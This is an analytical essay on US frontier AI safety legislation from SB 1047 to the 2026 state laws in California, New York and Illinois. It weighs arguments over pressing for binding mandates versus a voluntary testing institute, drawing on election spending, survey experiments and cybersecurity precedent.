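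SB 53 is stricter in one respect. The attorney general can seek a penalty as soon as a large developer breaks its own framework or fails to publish a required document, even if no one has been harmed. But the penalty is small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. She proposed what Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) called a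 complete rewrite. Legislative leaders won some concessions, and Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it.

The amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's law closely. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it copies the $500 million revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat $3 million instead of $30 million. The original penalties matched those SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train. New York's own addition is an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write further rules.

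Illinois went further than either state. Its Senate passed SB 315 by 52–5 and its House by 110–0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word from California's law, but restores the annual independent audit that California had dropped. Auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay may not depend on what they find. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors check whether a company has followed its own standards. SB 1047's auditors would also have checked whether it had met a legal duty of care.

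| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (New York, 2026) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Survived |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Survived; fewer incidents count |
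| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors and advisers working on critical risks | Mainly employees who manage safety risks | None of its own | Mainly employees who manage safety risks | Survived in two states |
| Annual independent audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 | Survived in Illinois only |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | No | No | Lost |
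| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No | Lost |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Much smaller, but no need to show harm |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 | |

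Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). Since developers release the same models everywhere, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the states had in effect created a national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues 2026) described the Illinois law as another piece of an "emerging patchwork". On frontier safety, "national standard" fits better because the laws share most of their definitions and duties.

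The federal government is hostile to state laws of this kind. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). No federal lawsuit against SB 53 appears to have followed so far.

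Congress could weaken the state laws more than the courts could. The draft Great American AI Act would preempt both existing and new state laws for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Illinois prepared for a federal law more compatible with its own. It will let developers comply with its act by following federal incident-reporting rules, but only if those rules are at least roughly as strict and also require independent audits.

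### The attempts in Congress

The Center for AI Policy asked Congress for much more than Wiener asked of California. In April 2024 it published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created a federal agency to license frontier AI. The agency would have sorted AI systems into tiers by how dangerous they seemed and required permits for developers of the more dangerous ones. It could also have ordered a halt in an emergency. The bill would also have made developers broadly liable for harm their systems caused. It remained a model bill, though licensing has returned to Congress in Schiff's MONITOR Act.

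Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it deployed the model anyway. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

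The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make testing compulsory but set no safety standard, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if the tests went badly. The Energy Department would have to use what it learned to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress within about a year, possibly including licensing. The senators chose that department, which has long experience with nuclear secrets, over CAISI, the voluntary institute. A federal mandate therefore need not depend on first making CAISI permanent. The two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, but the bill has not become law.

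### Did SB 1047 fail, or did it set the agenda?

Some people see SB 1047 as a defeat because it produced no law, its strongest provisions have not returned, and industry opponents learned to organise against AI safety bills. Others think that it forced governments to take catastrophic risk seriously, and that they responded with weaker laws. The bill's sponsors took the second view on the day of the veto, saying in Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that it had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. Campaigners often make such claims after a loss. Stronger evidence comes from CalChamber (2024), which thanked Newsom for the veto but also expected more work on AI standards the following year.

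Public documents for each step support the sponsors better than their own press release does. Newsom promised further legislation in his veto message and announced the expert group on the same day. Wiener's office traced SB 53 to that group, and the bill's supporters matched its provisions to the group's recommendations one by one. New York then amended its act to resemble SB 53, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as substantially modelled on both.

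California might have passed SB 53 even without the bitter fight over SB 1047 the year before. By 2025 the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the text of SB 53 acknowledges, and the legislature might have made the practice compulsory anyway. Newsom had also ordered studies of AI risk in 2023, before Wiener introduced either bill.

New York's experience suggests that the defeat of SB 1047 had lasting effects too. The state's legislature had passed a stronger bill, and Hochul weakened it using California's compromise as a model. If SB 1047 had become law, she would have had a much stricter model to copy. Illinois is evidence against this, since it added audits to what California's law requires and its bill still won almost every vote.

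Some missing evidence would help settle the matter. Records from Newsom's office might show whether he would have convened the experts if no bill had reached him. Lobbyists could say whether their companies tolerated SB 53 because they feared another SB 1047. Wiener's account is less useful because he has an interest in believing that his first bill mattered. If another state had written a similar law independently of California's bills, that would also count against the agenda-setting view.

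On the current record, SB 1047 probably hastened the disclosure laws and shaped their content. There is much less evidence that those laws will grow into limits on what companies may release. California's law requires yearly advice on which models and developers it should cover, but not on what it should require of them. Illinois will start publishing recommended changes to its act in 2029. New York may be able to move sooner because its new office can write rules without waiting for the legislature.

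## Does pressing for mandates use up political capital?

Advocates have spent a good deal of money and staff time on campaigns for binding AI laws, and those campaigns helped bring a rich, organised opponent into American elections. But they don't appear to have used up lawmakers' willingness to consider AI safety laws. Congress was more open to such laws in late 2026 than when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, mostly for reasons outside advocates' control.

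### The case for waiting

*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) makes the fullest argument that early mandates backfire. Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, wrote it two months after the veto of SB 1047. He thought safety groups had asked for too much when ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave them an unusual chance to be heard. SB 1047 had failed, Biden's executive order was in danger, and the European Union's AI Act had passed but used up a lot of goodwill. He doubted that campaigning had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely.

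Part of the trouble, in his view, is that a law aimed at future models burdens companies with reports and paperwork as soon as it takes effect, while its benefit is preventing a disaster years later. Nobody's life gets noticeably better in the meantime, so opponents can easily attack the law.

Early campaigns can also damage advocates' credibility. To justify restricting an industry, advocates have to describe the danger vividly. Leicht accepted that they usually hedge carefully, but the hedges get left out of short meetings and press coverage, and people remember the frightening scenario. His example was AI that helps people make pathogens. Some officials came to see that risk as more urgent than was justified, and when later evidence suggested that current models posed only a limited biological danger, the groups that had stressed it lost credibility.

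Third, pressing for mandates can create lasting opposition. SB 1047's critics included academics who favour open models and technology companies outside the largest few, and most of them stayed opposed even after Wiener's concessions. Leicht expected them to regroup quickly when the next bill appeared, because they now knew one another and which attacks to use. He also thought some of the bill's allies had hurt it. When an actors' union endorses an AI safety bill, critics can say that the bill's supporters just want to slow AI down to protect their own interests.

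He argued that advocates should have used their first opportunity to fund, codify and protect government AI institutes. Founding one provokes little organised resistance, since no company has to do anything. Its staff build up expertise, and lawmakers will listen to an established government office when the risks become concrete. He blamed the American institute's vulnerability on the contentious policy around it.

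Leicht's advice assumes that AI will become dangerous gradually, with warnings along the way and further chances to legislate. He conceded that his argument is less persuasive if capabilities jump without warning. He thought that anyone who saw 2023 and 2024 as the only chance should have pushed harder than they did.

### The case for pressing on

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, replied to Leicht in a 2025 series of essays. He thought that safety groups did far too little advocacy. He estimated that the field employed three researchers for every advocate working on American AI governance. He thought advocates should outnumber researchers, because people already understood why companies release models too early, and the political effort to change those companies' incentives was missing.

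He thinks waiting would postpone the fight without making it easier, because opponents will turn up whenever a serious bill is introduced. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and would need most of them anyway for work on copyright, electricity and privacy. A bill takes months to pass, and a public relations firm can prepare a campaign against it in a couple of weeks.

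Green-Lowe also thought that silence damages credibility, because people who warn of catastrophe for years without proposing a law start to look insincere, and experts who keep quiet about a danger until somebody dies look worse. Advocates also learn to lobby mainly through practice.

He admitted that advocacy can backfire if advocates are rude or sound partisan, but he thought this was easy to fix. About four hours of training per person would mostly stop advocates from sounding partisan, and groups could hire from both parties and insist on cosponsors from both.

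Green-Lowe was surely right that no AI safety law was going to pass without 299 lobbyists noticing. He did less to answer Leicht's worry about lasting opposition, which was that opponents leave the first fight better organised than they entered it. If advocates improve with practice, their opponents do too. Green-Lowe also had an interest in his conclusion, since he was asking donors to double or triple the budgets of advocacy groups, including his own.

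But codifying an institute also took more political capital than Leicht supposed. In the month his essay appeared, Ted Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans kept a bill with purely voluntary provisions out of the defense package.

### What a campaign spends

"Political capital" covers several resources, and a campaign can drain one while adding to another.

Credibility depends more on what advocates predict than on what they ask for. A group could demand a mandate in sober terms or ask for a voluntary institute in sensational ones. Leicht would answer that sober terms seldom persuade a legislature to restrict a powerful industry. California's experience partly supports this, since SB 53 drew on a measured expert report and passed easily but restricted companies much less than SB 1047 would have. Credibility can also recover. Attacks on critical infrastructure were among the main concerns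 named in SB 1047 in 2024, and by the autumn of 2026 autonomous cyberattacks were a large part of why Congress was paying attention to AI. Advocates who had warned of them early looked more credible than they had when Leicht was writing, although they could not have known which warning would come true first.

Safety groups' relationships with companies survived the fight over California's SB 1047 better than one might expect. The coalition behind the 2024 codification letters grew between July, when the bill was still before the legislature, and October, after the veto. Businesses could evidently oppose the safety groups on the state bill and still work with them on codification.

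Relationships with Republicans suffered more, but SB 1047 probably wasn't the main cause. Cruz was already attacking the codification bill over Biden's executive order before California's legislature had finished voting. The order placed fairly light requirements on developers. Some had to report safety tests to the government, but the order did not stop them from releasing a model that had done badly. A mild order from a Democratic president seems to have hurt advocates' relationships with Senate Republicans more than an ambitious bill in a state legislature did.

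That damage does not seem to have lasted. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rates every member of Congress from 1, an AI sceptic, to 5, an AI booster. The average Republican and the average Democrat scored similarly on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and differed widely only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

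Mandates compete with codification most directly for legislative time. SB 1047, a California bill, used none of Congress's time. Federal mandate bills do, but by mid-September 2026 none had moved ahead of the codification bill in the queue for the House floor. Codification is more likely to lose attention than floor time, because a small bill needs somebody senior to care about it, and the senators who knew this one best had moved on to broader safety bills. If one of those bills passes, codification may pass as part of it, but if they fail, codification will have lost several months of the senators' attention.

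A campaign for mandates uses up staff time and money. A lobbyist who spends a week on an audit bill can't spend it on CAISI's budget, which is a real loss in an organisation of ten people. The loss of money is harder to judge, because a donor who funds a fight over regulation might never have funded a campaign to codify a testing office.

### Does a bold demand help a modest one?

Some advocates think a strong demand makes weaker ones look reasonable. *Explaining the Joke*, an essay in favour of pausing AI development, credits Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause, with the claim that fringe groups give moderates more room to work. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. A negative one occurs when radicals make the whole movement look unreasonable.

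Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in all, the first on animal rights and the second on climate change. Each participant read about two activist groups in turn. The researchers gave the first group either a moderate or a radical agenda and either moderate or radical tactics. The second group was always the same moderate organisation, and the researchers measured how much people supported it. In the climate experiment, the moderate agenda was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical one was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, while the radical ones included damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

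| Support for the moderate group | Other group used moderate tactics | Other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights experiment | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate experiment | 69.31 | 73.15 |

The two experiments used different scales, but in both, radical tactics increased support for the moderates by about 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. A radical agenda made no significant difference to that support in either experiment (p = 0.72 and p = 0.71).

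The second result is the relevant one for AI policy because advocates who ask for licensing instead of voluntary testing are pursuing a bolder agenda by ordinary means, such as lobbying and writing model bills. Simpson and colleagues give them no reason to expect that the bolder request will make codification either more or less popular. The bolder group itself does lose support. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group averaged 4.46 when its agenda was moderate and 2.53 when it was radical.

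The researchers acknowledge that their design favoured a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which sharpens the contrast. With more time in between, people might have failed to distinguish the groups. The idea is also hard to apply to AI because the effect needs a separate moderate group to benefit from the comparison, and in the summer of 2024 the groups sponsoring SB 1047 were also asking Congress to codify AISI.

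Evidence from outside the laboratory comes mainly from studies of Just Stop Oil, a British group known for blocking roads. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after one of its campaigns and found that those who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. A later article, *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (2026), concludes that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public or policymakers against Net Zero policies, but that its effect on support for the climate movement was more ambiguous. Both studies concern disruptive tactics, so their relevance to a lobbying campaign is limited.

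Legislators might respond differently from survey participants because they bargain, and a company may accept a disclosure law because it fears a licensing law. That could be how SB 1047 helped SB 53, but none of these studies measured the effect of fearing a worse alternative. Some campaigners for a pause argue that SB 1047 was already a moderate bill and the industry fought it hard anyway, so moderation gained its sponsors very little.

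### An opponent with $100 million

Leicht's forecast of a stronger opposition came true in August 2025, when Leading the Future launched. It is a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Sataua 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The network supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws.

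Estimates of Leading the Future's funds vary. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts its initial funds at around $100 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the group was announcing that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. In June, WYSU (2026), a public radio station, gave a figure of more than $75 million for Leading the Future. By any of these figures, it had far more money than the groups that had campaigned for SB 1047.

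The campaigns for mandates seem to have played a part in the network's creation, but AI investors would probably have set up something similar by 2026 even if Wiener had never introduced a bill. NOTUS reported that one of the first candidates the network opposed was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The network also exists partly to override state AI laws, so it would have had less to do if no state had passed any. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes it as one of several groups that copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 on punishing unfriendly candidates and rewarding friendly ones. AI investors had seen that approach work, and they had plenty of other reasons to want influence in Congress.

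The fight over regulation attracted new money to both sides. Public First, a rival network, started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it and support stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, whose group organised the 2024 codification letters, has spoken for the network. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to it, on condition that none of the money is spent on elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PAC side, according to Sledge. By late June 2026, safety-aligned groups had spent nearly $28 million on elections and groups such as Leading the Future had spent $22 million, Fortune (2026) reported. But opponents have long called safety rules a way for leading laboratories to keep out competitors, and a network that depends on Anthropic makes that charge easier to believe.

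The biggest contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District in June. Public First spent about $15 million to support Bores, about half of what safety-aligned groups had spent by then, and Bores lost. If political capital means money, this was the clearest case of advocates using it up. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district still chose someone who favoured regulation.

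After New York, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table shows some of the contests they or their allies took part in, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Industry-aligned spending | Safety-aligned spending | Result |
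|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th (primary) | More than $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
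| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | – | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Both networks could quote much better records than this because they also backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how much this practice can inflate a super PAC's record. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

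For advocates, the main danger of a group like Leading the Future is that lawmakers will avoid AI bills for fear of becoming its next target. There is little sign of that so far. Pritzker signed the Illinois law two weeks after Bores's defeat, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same month. After the June primaries, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) judged that candidates who wanted safety regulation were "far from silenced", and that the industry's money had made AI more visible to voters. Stan reported that by October even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still finished the cycle with just over $20 million, which is plenty to fund a new effort.

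### What were voters voting on?

The 2026 midterms don't clearly show public demand for AI regulation, because voters' anger about AI was mostly about data centers. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives some of the credit to that anger. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. In South Carolina, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements that called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and linked the issue to the cost of living. People can object to the noise and power use of a data center near their homes without having any view on whether a laboratory should test its models for biological risks.

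It is also unclear how many seats the issue decided. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had been AI boosters, but this means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too. Trump's approval, the cost of living and corruption were also major campaign themes. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had found that candidates were not definitively winning or losing on AI alone.

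Polls are not much more help on the choice between voluntary and required testing. The Gallup survey that Newsweek cites, in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community, was not about testing. The 2024 poll in which most Californians backed SB 1047 is more relevant because it concerned an actual mandate, but it covered only one state and did not offer a voluntary programme as the alternative. Someone who supports a mandate in such a poll might be just as happy with a permanent CAISI. Advocates would learn more from a survey in which people read descriptions of both options, chose one, and said whether that preference would affect their vote.

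The public mood still helps advocates of mandates, because a lawmaker who votes to regulate AI companies now runs less risk of annoying voters. But advocates did little to create that mood, and it may not extend to the rules they care about most.

### What would have happened anyway?

Several of the largest changes since 2024 would probably have happened whether advocates had put an institute or mandates first. Trump's election doomed Biden's order and made AISI look like a leftover from the previous government. Groups that had asked only for an institute would have faced the same change of president and objection from Cruz. Then in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model and a run of autonomous cyberattacks, rather than any lobbying campaign, made officials take dangerous capabilities seriously, including officials who had come to power promising less regulation.

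These events make it hard to attribute Congress's new interest to the pressure for mandates. They also weaken Leicht's evidence, because much of the damage he described in December 2024 came from the change of administration. The period between SB 1047's defeat and the incidents of 2026 is a better test. If the campaign for the bill had used up lawmakers' goodwill, its opponents should have done well in 2025. Instead, two attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws failed that year because members of both parties opposed them, NOTUS reported, and California and New York enacted safety laws. Many of the members who opposed the limits were defending states' rights or had other worries about AI, so safety advocates cannot take all the credit. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that SB 1047 had turned lawmakers against AI safety legislation.

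Leicht was right that a second opportunity would come. He expected that by then the institutes would have built up enough authority for their recommendations to be taken seriously. By the autumn of 2026, CAISI had tested far more models than seemed likely two years earlier, but its authority depended on the administration, which could decide when it made public statements. The campaigns for mandates had produced three state laws, as well as bill texts with audit rules, incident reports and licensing schemes that members of Congress could adapt. Outsiders could use these laws and texts without permission.

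## Does a voluntary programme lead to a mandate or replace it?

A voluntary programme can do either. Experiments suggest that when nearly every company joins one, people lose interest in a much stricter law, though they may become more willing to make the voluntary practice itself compulsory. In American cybersecurity policy, it mattered at least as much whether an agency already had the legal power to impose rules when a disaster made them popular.

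### Experiments on crowding out

A weak measure crowds out a strong one if it reduces support for it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can use modest voluntary efforts to crowd out strict environmental rules. ("Preempt" in their title just means "head off". It has nothing to do with federal law overriding state law.) Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), a supplement to the article, describes whom they surveyed:

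- 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group;
- 1,722 people who had signed an online petition on climate change;
- 1,708 American adults, weighted to resemble the population;
- 923 government officials in 2015 and another 608 in 2016, most of them local.

Each person first said whether the government should adopt a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic food packaging or a requirement that every new car get at least 60 miles per gallon. The researchers then asked the same question again, this time supposing that companies had taken voluntary steps. The scenarios varied in whether all or only half of the companies in the industry took part, and in how large their effort was. For packaging, a large effort meant containers with 70% recycled content and a small one meant 30%. For cars, the small effort was a promise of 40 miles per gallon, close to what federal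 law already required.

The table shows the change in support for the strict rule, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each of these groups answered questions about three rules, and the ranges show how the average differed across the three.

| | All firms, large effort | All firms, small effort | Half of firms, large effort | Half of firms, small effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
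| Petition signers | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Officials (2015) | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

A small effort by every firm reduced support for regulation far more than a large effort by half of them. Ordinary voters also responded more when all firms joined, and they didn't distinguish large efforts from small ones.

In the 2016 survey of officials, Malhotra and colleagues varied participation more finely.

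| Share of firms taking part | Change in the share of officials supporting regulation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 50% | −2 |
| 55% | +1 |
| 75% | −3 |
| 95% | −6 |
| 100% | −11 |

The last few firms made a big difference. Perhaps a handful of holdouts is enough to remind officials why they might want a law.

Malhotra (2019) simulated the political effects of these results. Supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases without any voluntary action, in 4% if every firm joined a demanding programme, and in 16% if every firm joined an undemanding one.

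These are large effects, but the experimental conditions favoured companies. Participants had no reason to doubt that the firms would keep their word, and they answered straight away, without hearing from an environmental group that 40 miles per gallon was almost what the law required anyway. Only about 9% of the officials invited in 2015 completed the survey, and about 6% in 2016. To check whether asking people the same question twice had affected their answers, the researchers repeated the experiment on two of the rules in 2018 with about 4,000 new participants, some of whom answered only once. The results were much the same.

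It is also reasonable to want a ban less once companies have dealt with part of the problem. Advocates should worry more that the size of the companies' effort mattered so little.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found evidence more encouraging to advocates of mandates. They ran two studies on how support for a law changes after companies announce that they are adopting the practice it would require, as some have with sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. The announcements could increase support, although the effect depended on people's political views. One possible reason is that a company's decision alerts people to a problem they had not thought needed regulation.

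The two findings can be reconciled, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had just agreed to do, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further. A voluntary programme might therefore help advocates turn existing practice into law but make stricter laws harder to pass. California's experience fits this pattern. SB 53, which required developers to keep publishing safety frameworks, met much less resistance than SB 1047, which would have restricted what they could release. But two bills are not much evidence, and they differed in other ways.

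In both of these articles, the voluntary effort came from companies. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein's *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019) is closer to the case for a federal institute because the weaker measure was a public policy. In six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, participants considered a carbon tax either alone or alongside a "nudge" that would put households on a green energy plan unless they opted out. Offering the nudge reduced support for the tax. The researchers thought it gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When they made the tax seem less costly and disclosed how little the nudge would achieve, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax, and people liked the nudge just as much.

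Supporters of codifying AISI promised Congress in their 2024 letters that it would build trust in AI. Advocates would probably do less damage to the case for a mandate if they described it as a small office that could not stop a dangerous release, though that description might have attracted fewer corporate signatures to the letters.

Even if a law eventually follows, a voluntary programme may postpone it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) mathematically models how activists, companies and regulators respond to one another. In the model, when the regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to head off public rules. This saves some administrative costs but leads to delays, and on balance it helps companies and harms activists.

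### How a government institute differs

None of these experiments involved a government office that tests products. In Malhotra and colleagues' scenarios, companies reduced the harm by recycling more plastic or fishing in fewer places. CAISI's agreements don't oblige a company to make its models safer. CAISI tests a model and reports what it found, and the company decides what to do. A lawmaker who understood this would have little reason to think the problem had been dealt with.

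The government also learns more from an institute than from companies' promises. Staff who have tested dozens of models can help draft a law, advise a committee, or notice when a developer's safety report is misleading.

A voluntary programme is not always a company's attempt to escape regulation. Coglianese and Nash's *Motivating Without Mandates* describes how governments around the world have spent decades encouraging firms to protect the environment without ordering them to. Some of the American programmes began when no serious regulation was expected, so companies had little to avoid.

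But government involvement could also make crowding out worse. People may find government testing more reassuring than a company's word, and few will know that the company could have refused it. CAISI has signed up most of the leading American developers, which adds to this risk because support for regulation fell furthest in the experiments when every firm joined. Researchers could settle the question fairly cheaply by telling some people about CAISI's testing and others about the companies' own testing, then asking both groups whether they want a licensing law.

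### How early measures can build support for later ones

Advocates who see the institute as a step toward binding mandates can draw on research into climate policy. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) observed in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* that California and the European Union had promoted clean technology before they put a price on carbon, though many economists would have started with the price. Promoting clean technology created businesses that wanted stricter climate policy, and it reduced the cost of the equipment that other companies would need once carbon became expensive.

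Pahle and colleagues (2018) developed this into a general framework in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency*, using Germany and California as their cases. They identified obstacles that stop governments from tightening a policy, such as high costs, hostile interest groups, weak institutions and the fear that other countries will free-ride, and then looked for early measures that could remove each one.

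In Germany, for example, the law required grid operators from 2000 to buy renewable electricity at fixed prices, usually for twenty years. Manufacturers, installers and the many households with rooftop panels gained a financial interest in keeping the policy. Solar panels became much cheaper as production grew, which made stricter climate targets cheaper to meet.

A voluntary AI institute can give the government expertise before a mandate requires it. It might also make a mandate cheaper and easier to defend. If CAISI developed a reliable test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a law could require companies to run it, and opponents could no longer say that the science was too immature.

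The institute is much worse at creating allies. German climate policy made money for thousands of businesses and households. Few people profit from an office with a $10 million budget, and the companies that volunteer for its tests gain nothing from stricter rules. Illinois may build more political support for AI safety by requiring annual audits from 2028, because audit firms will have paying customers and a reason to lobby other states for the same requirement.

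The climate cases also differ from a voluntary institute in that Germany's early measure was binding and required grid operators to buy renewable power. The research is therefore better evidence for starting with a small mandate than with a voluntary programme. Germany and California took well over a decade to move from their first measures to much stricter ones, and Meckling and colleagues warned that businesses that profit from an early policy may fight to keep it as it is.

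### The NIST cybersecurity framework

The closest American precedent involves the same agency. In 2012, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins tried to pass a law on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as power plants and pipelines. Their original bill would have let the Department of Homeland Security require the most important operators to meet security standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and many Republicans objected, so the sponsors made the standards voluntary and offered incentives for following them. Even so, on 2 August the bill won only 52 votes in the Senate, eight short of the 60 needed to end debate.

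In February 2013 President Barack Obama did what he could without Congress and ordered NIST to work with industry on a voluntary framework of good security practices, which NIST published a year later. In December 2014 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which made this kind of work a permanent part of NIST's job. The act also barred federal, state, local and tribal agencies from using information that companies gave NIST for this work to regulate those companies. Obernolte's 2026 bill to codify CAISI contains a very similar clause.

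Many companies adopted the framework over the next few years, and in 2017 Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. Pipeline operators were still free to ignore it, and their security guidelines from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) were also voluntary.

On 7 May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a system that carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. Later that month, TSA ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks within 12 hours, and in July it ordered them to adopt specific protections. In March 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents once the government had written the detailed rules.

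Supporters of the stepping-stone view can point out that NIST's work helped regulators. Operators complained that the orders TSA rushed out in 2021 were too rigid, and the agency rewrote them the following year. When TSA proposed permanent rules in 2024, it drew on NIST's framework. Without NIST's years of work on the subject with industry, TSA would have had less to build on.

Supporters of the substitute view can answer that almost nine years passed between the Senate vote and the first binding orders for pipelines. But the framework can't have started that delay, because the 2012 bill failed before NIST began work. The framework may have made later Congresses less interested in trying again, though this is hard to tell because the same opponents would have resisted a new bill anyway.

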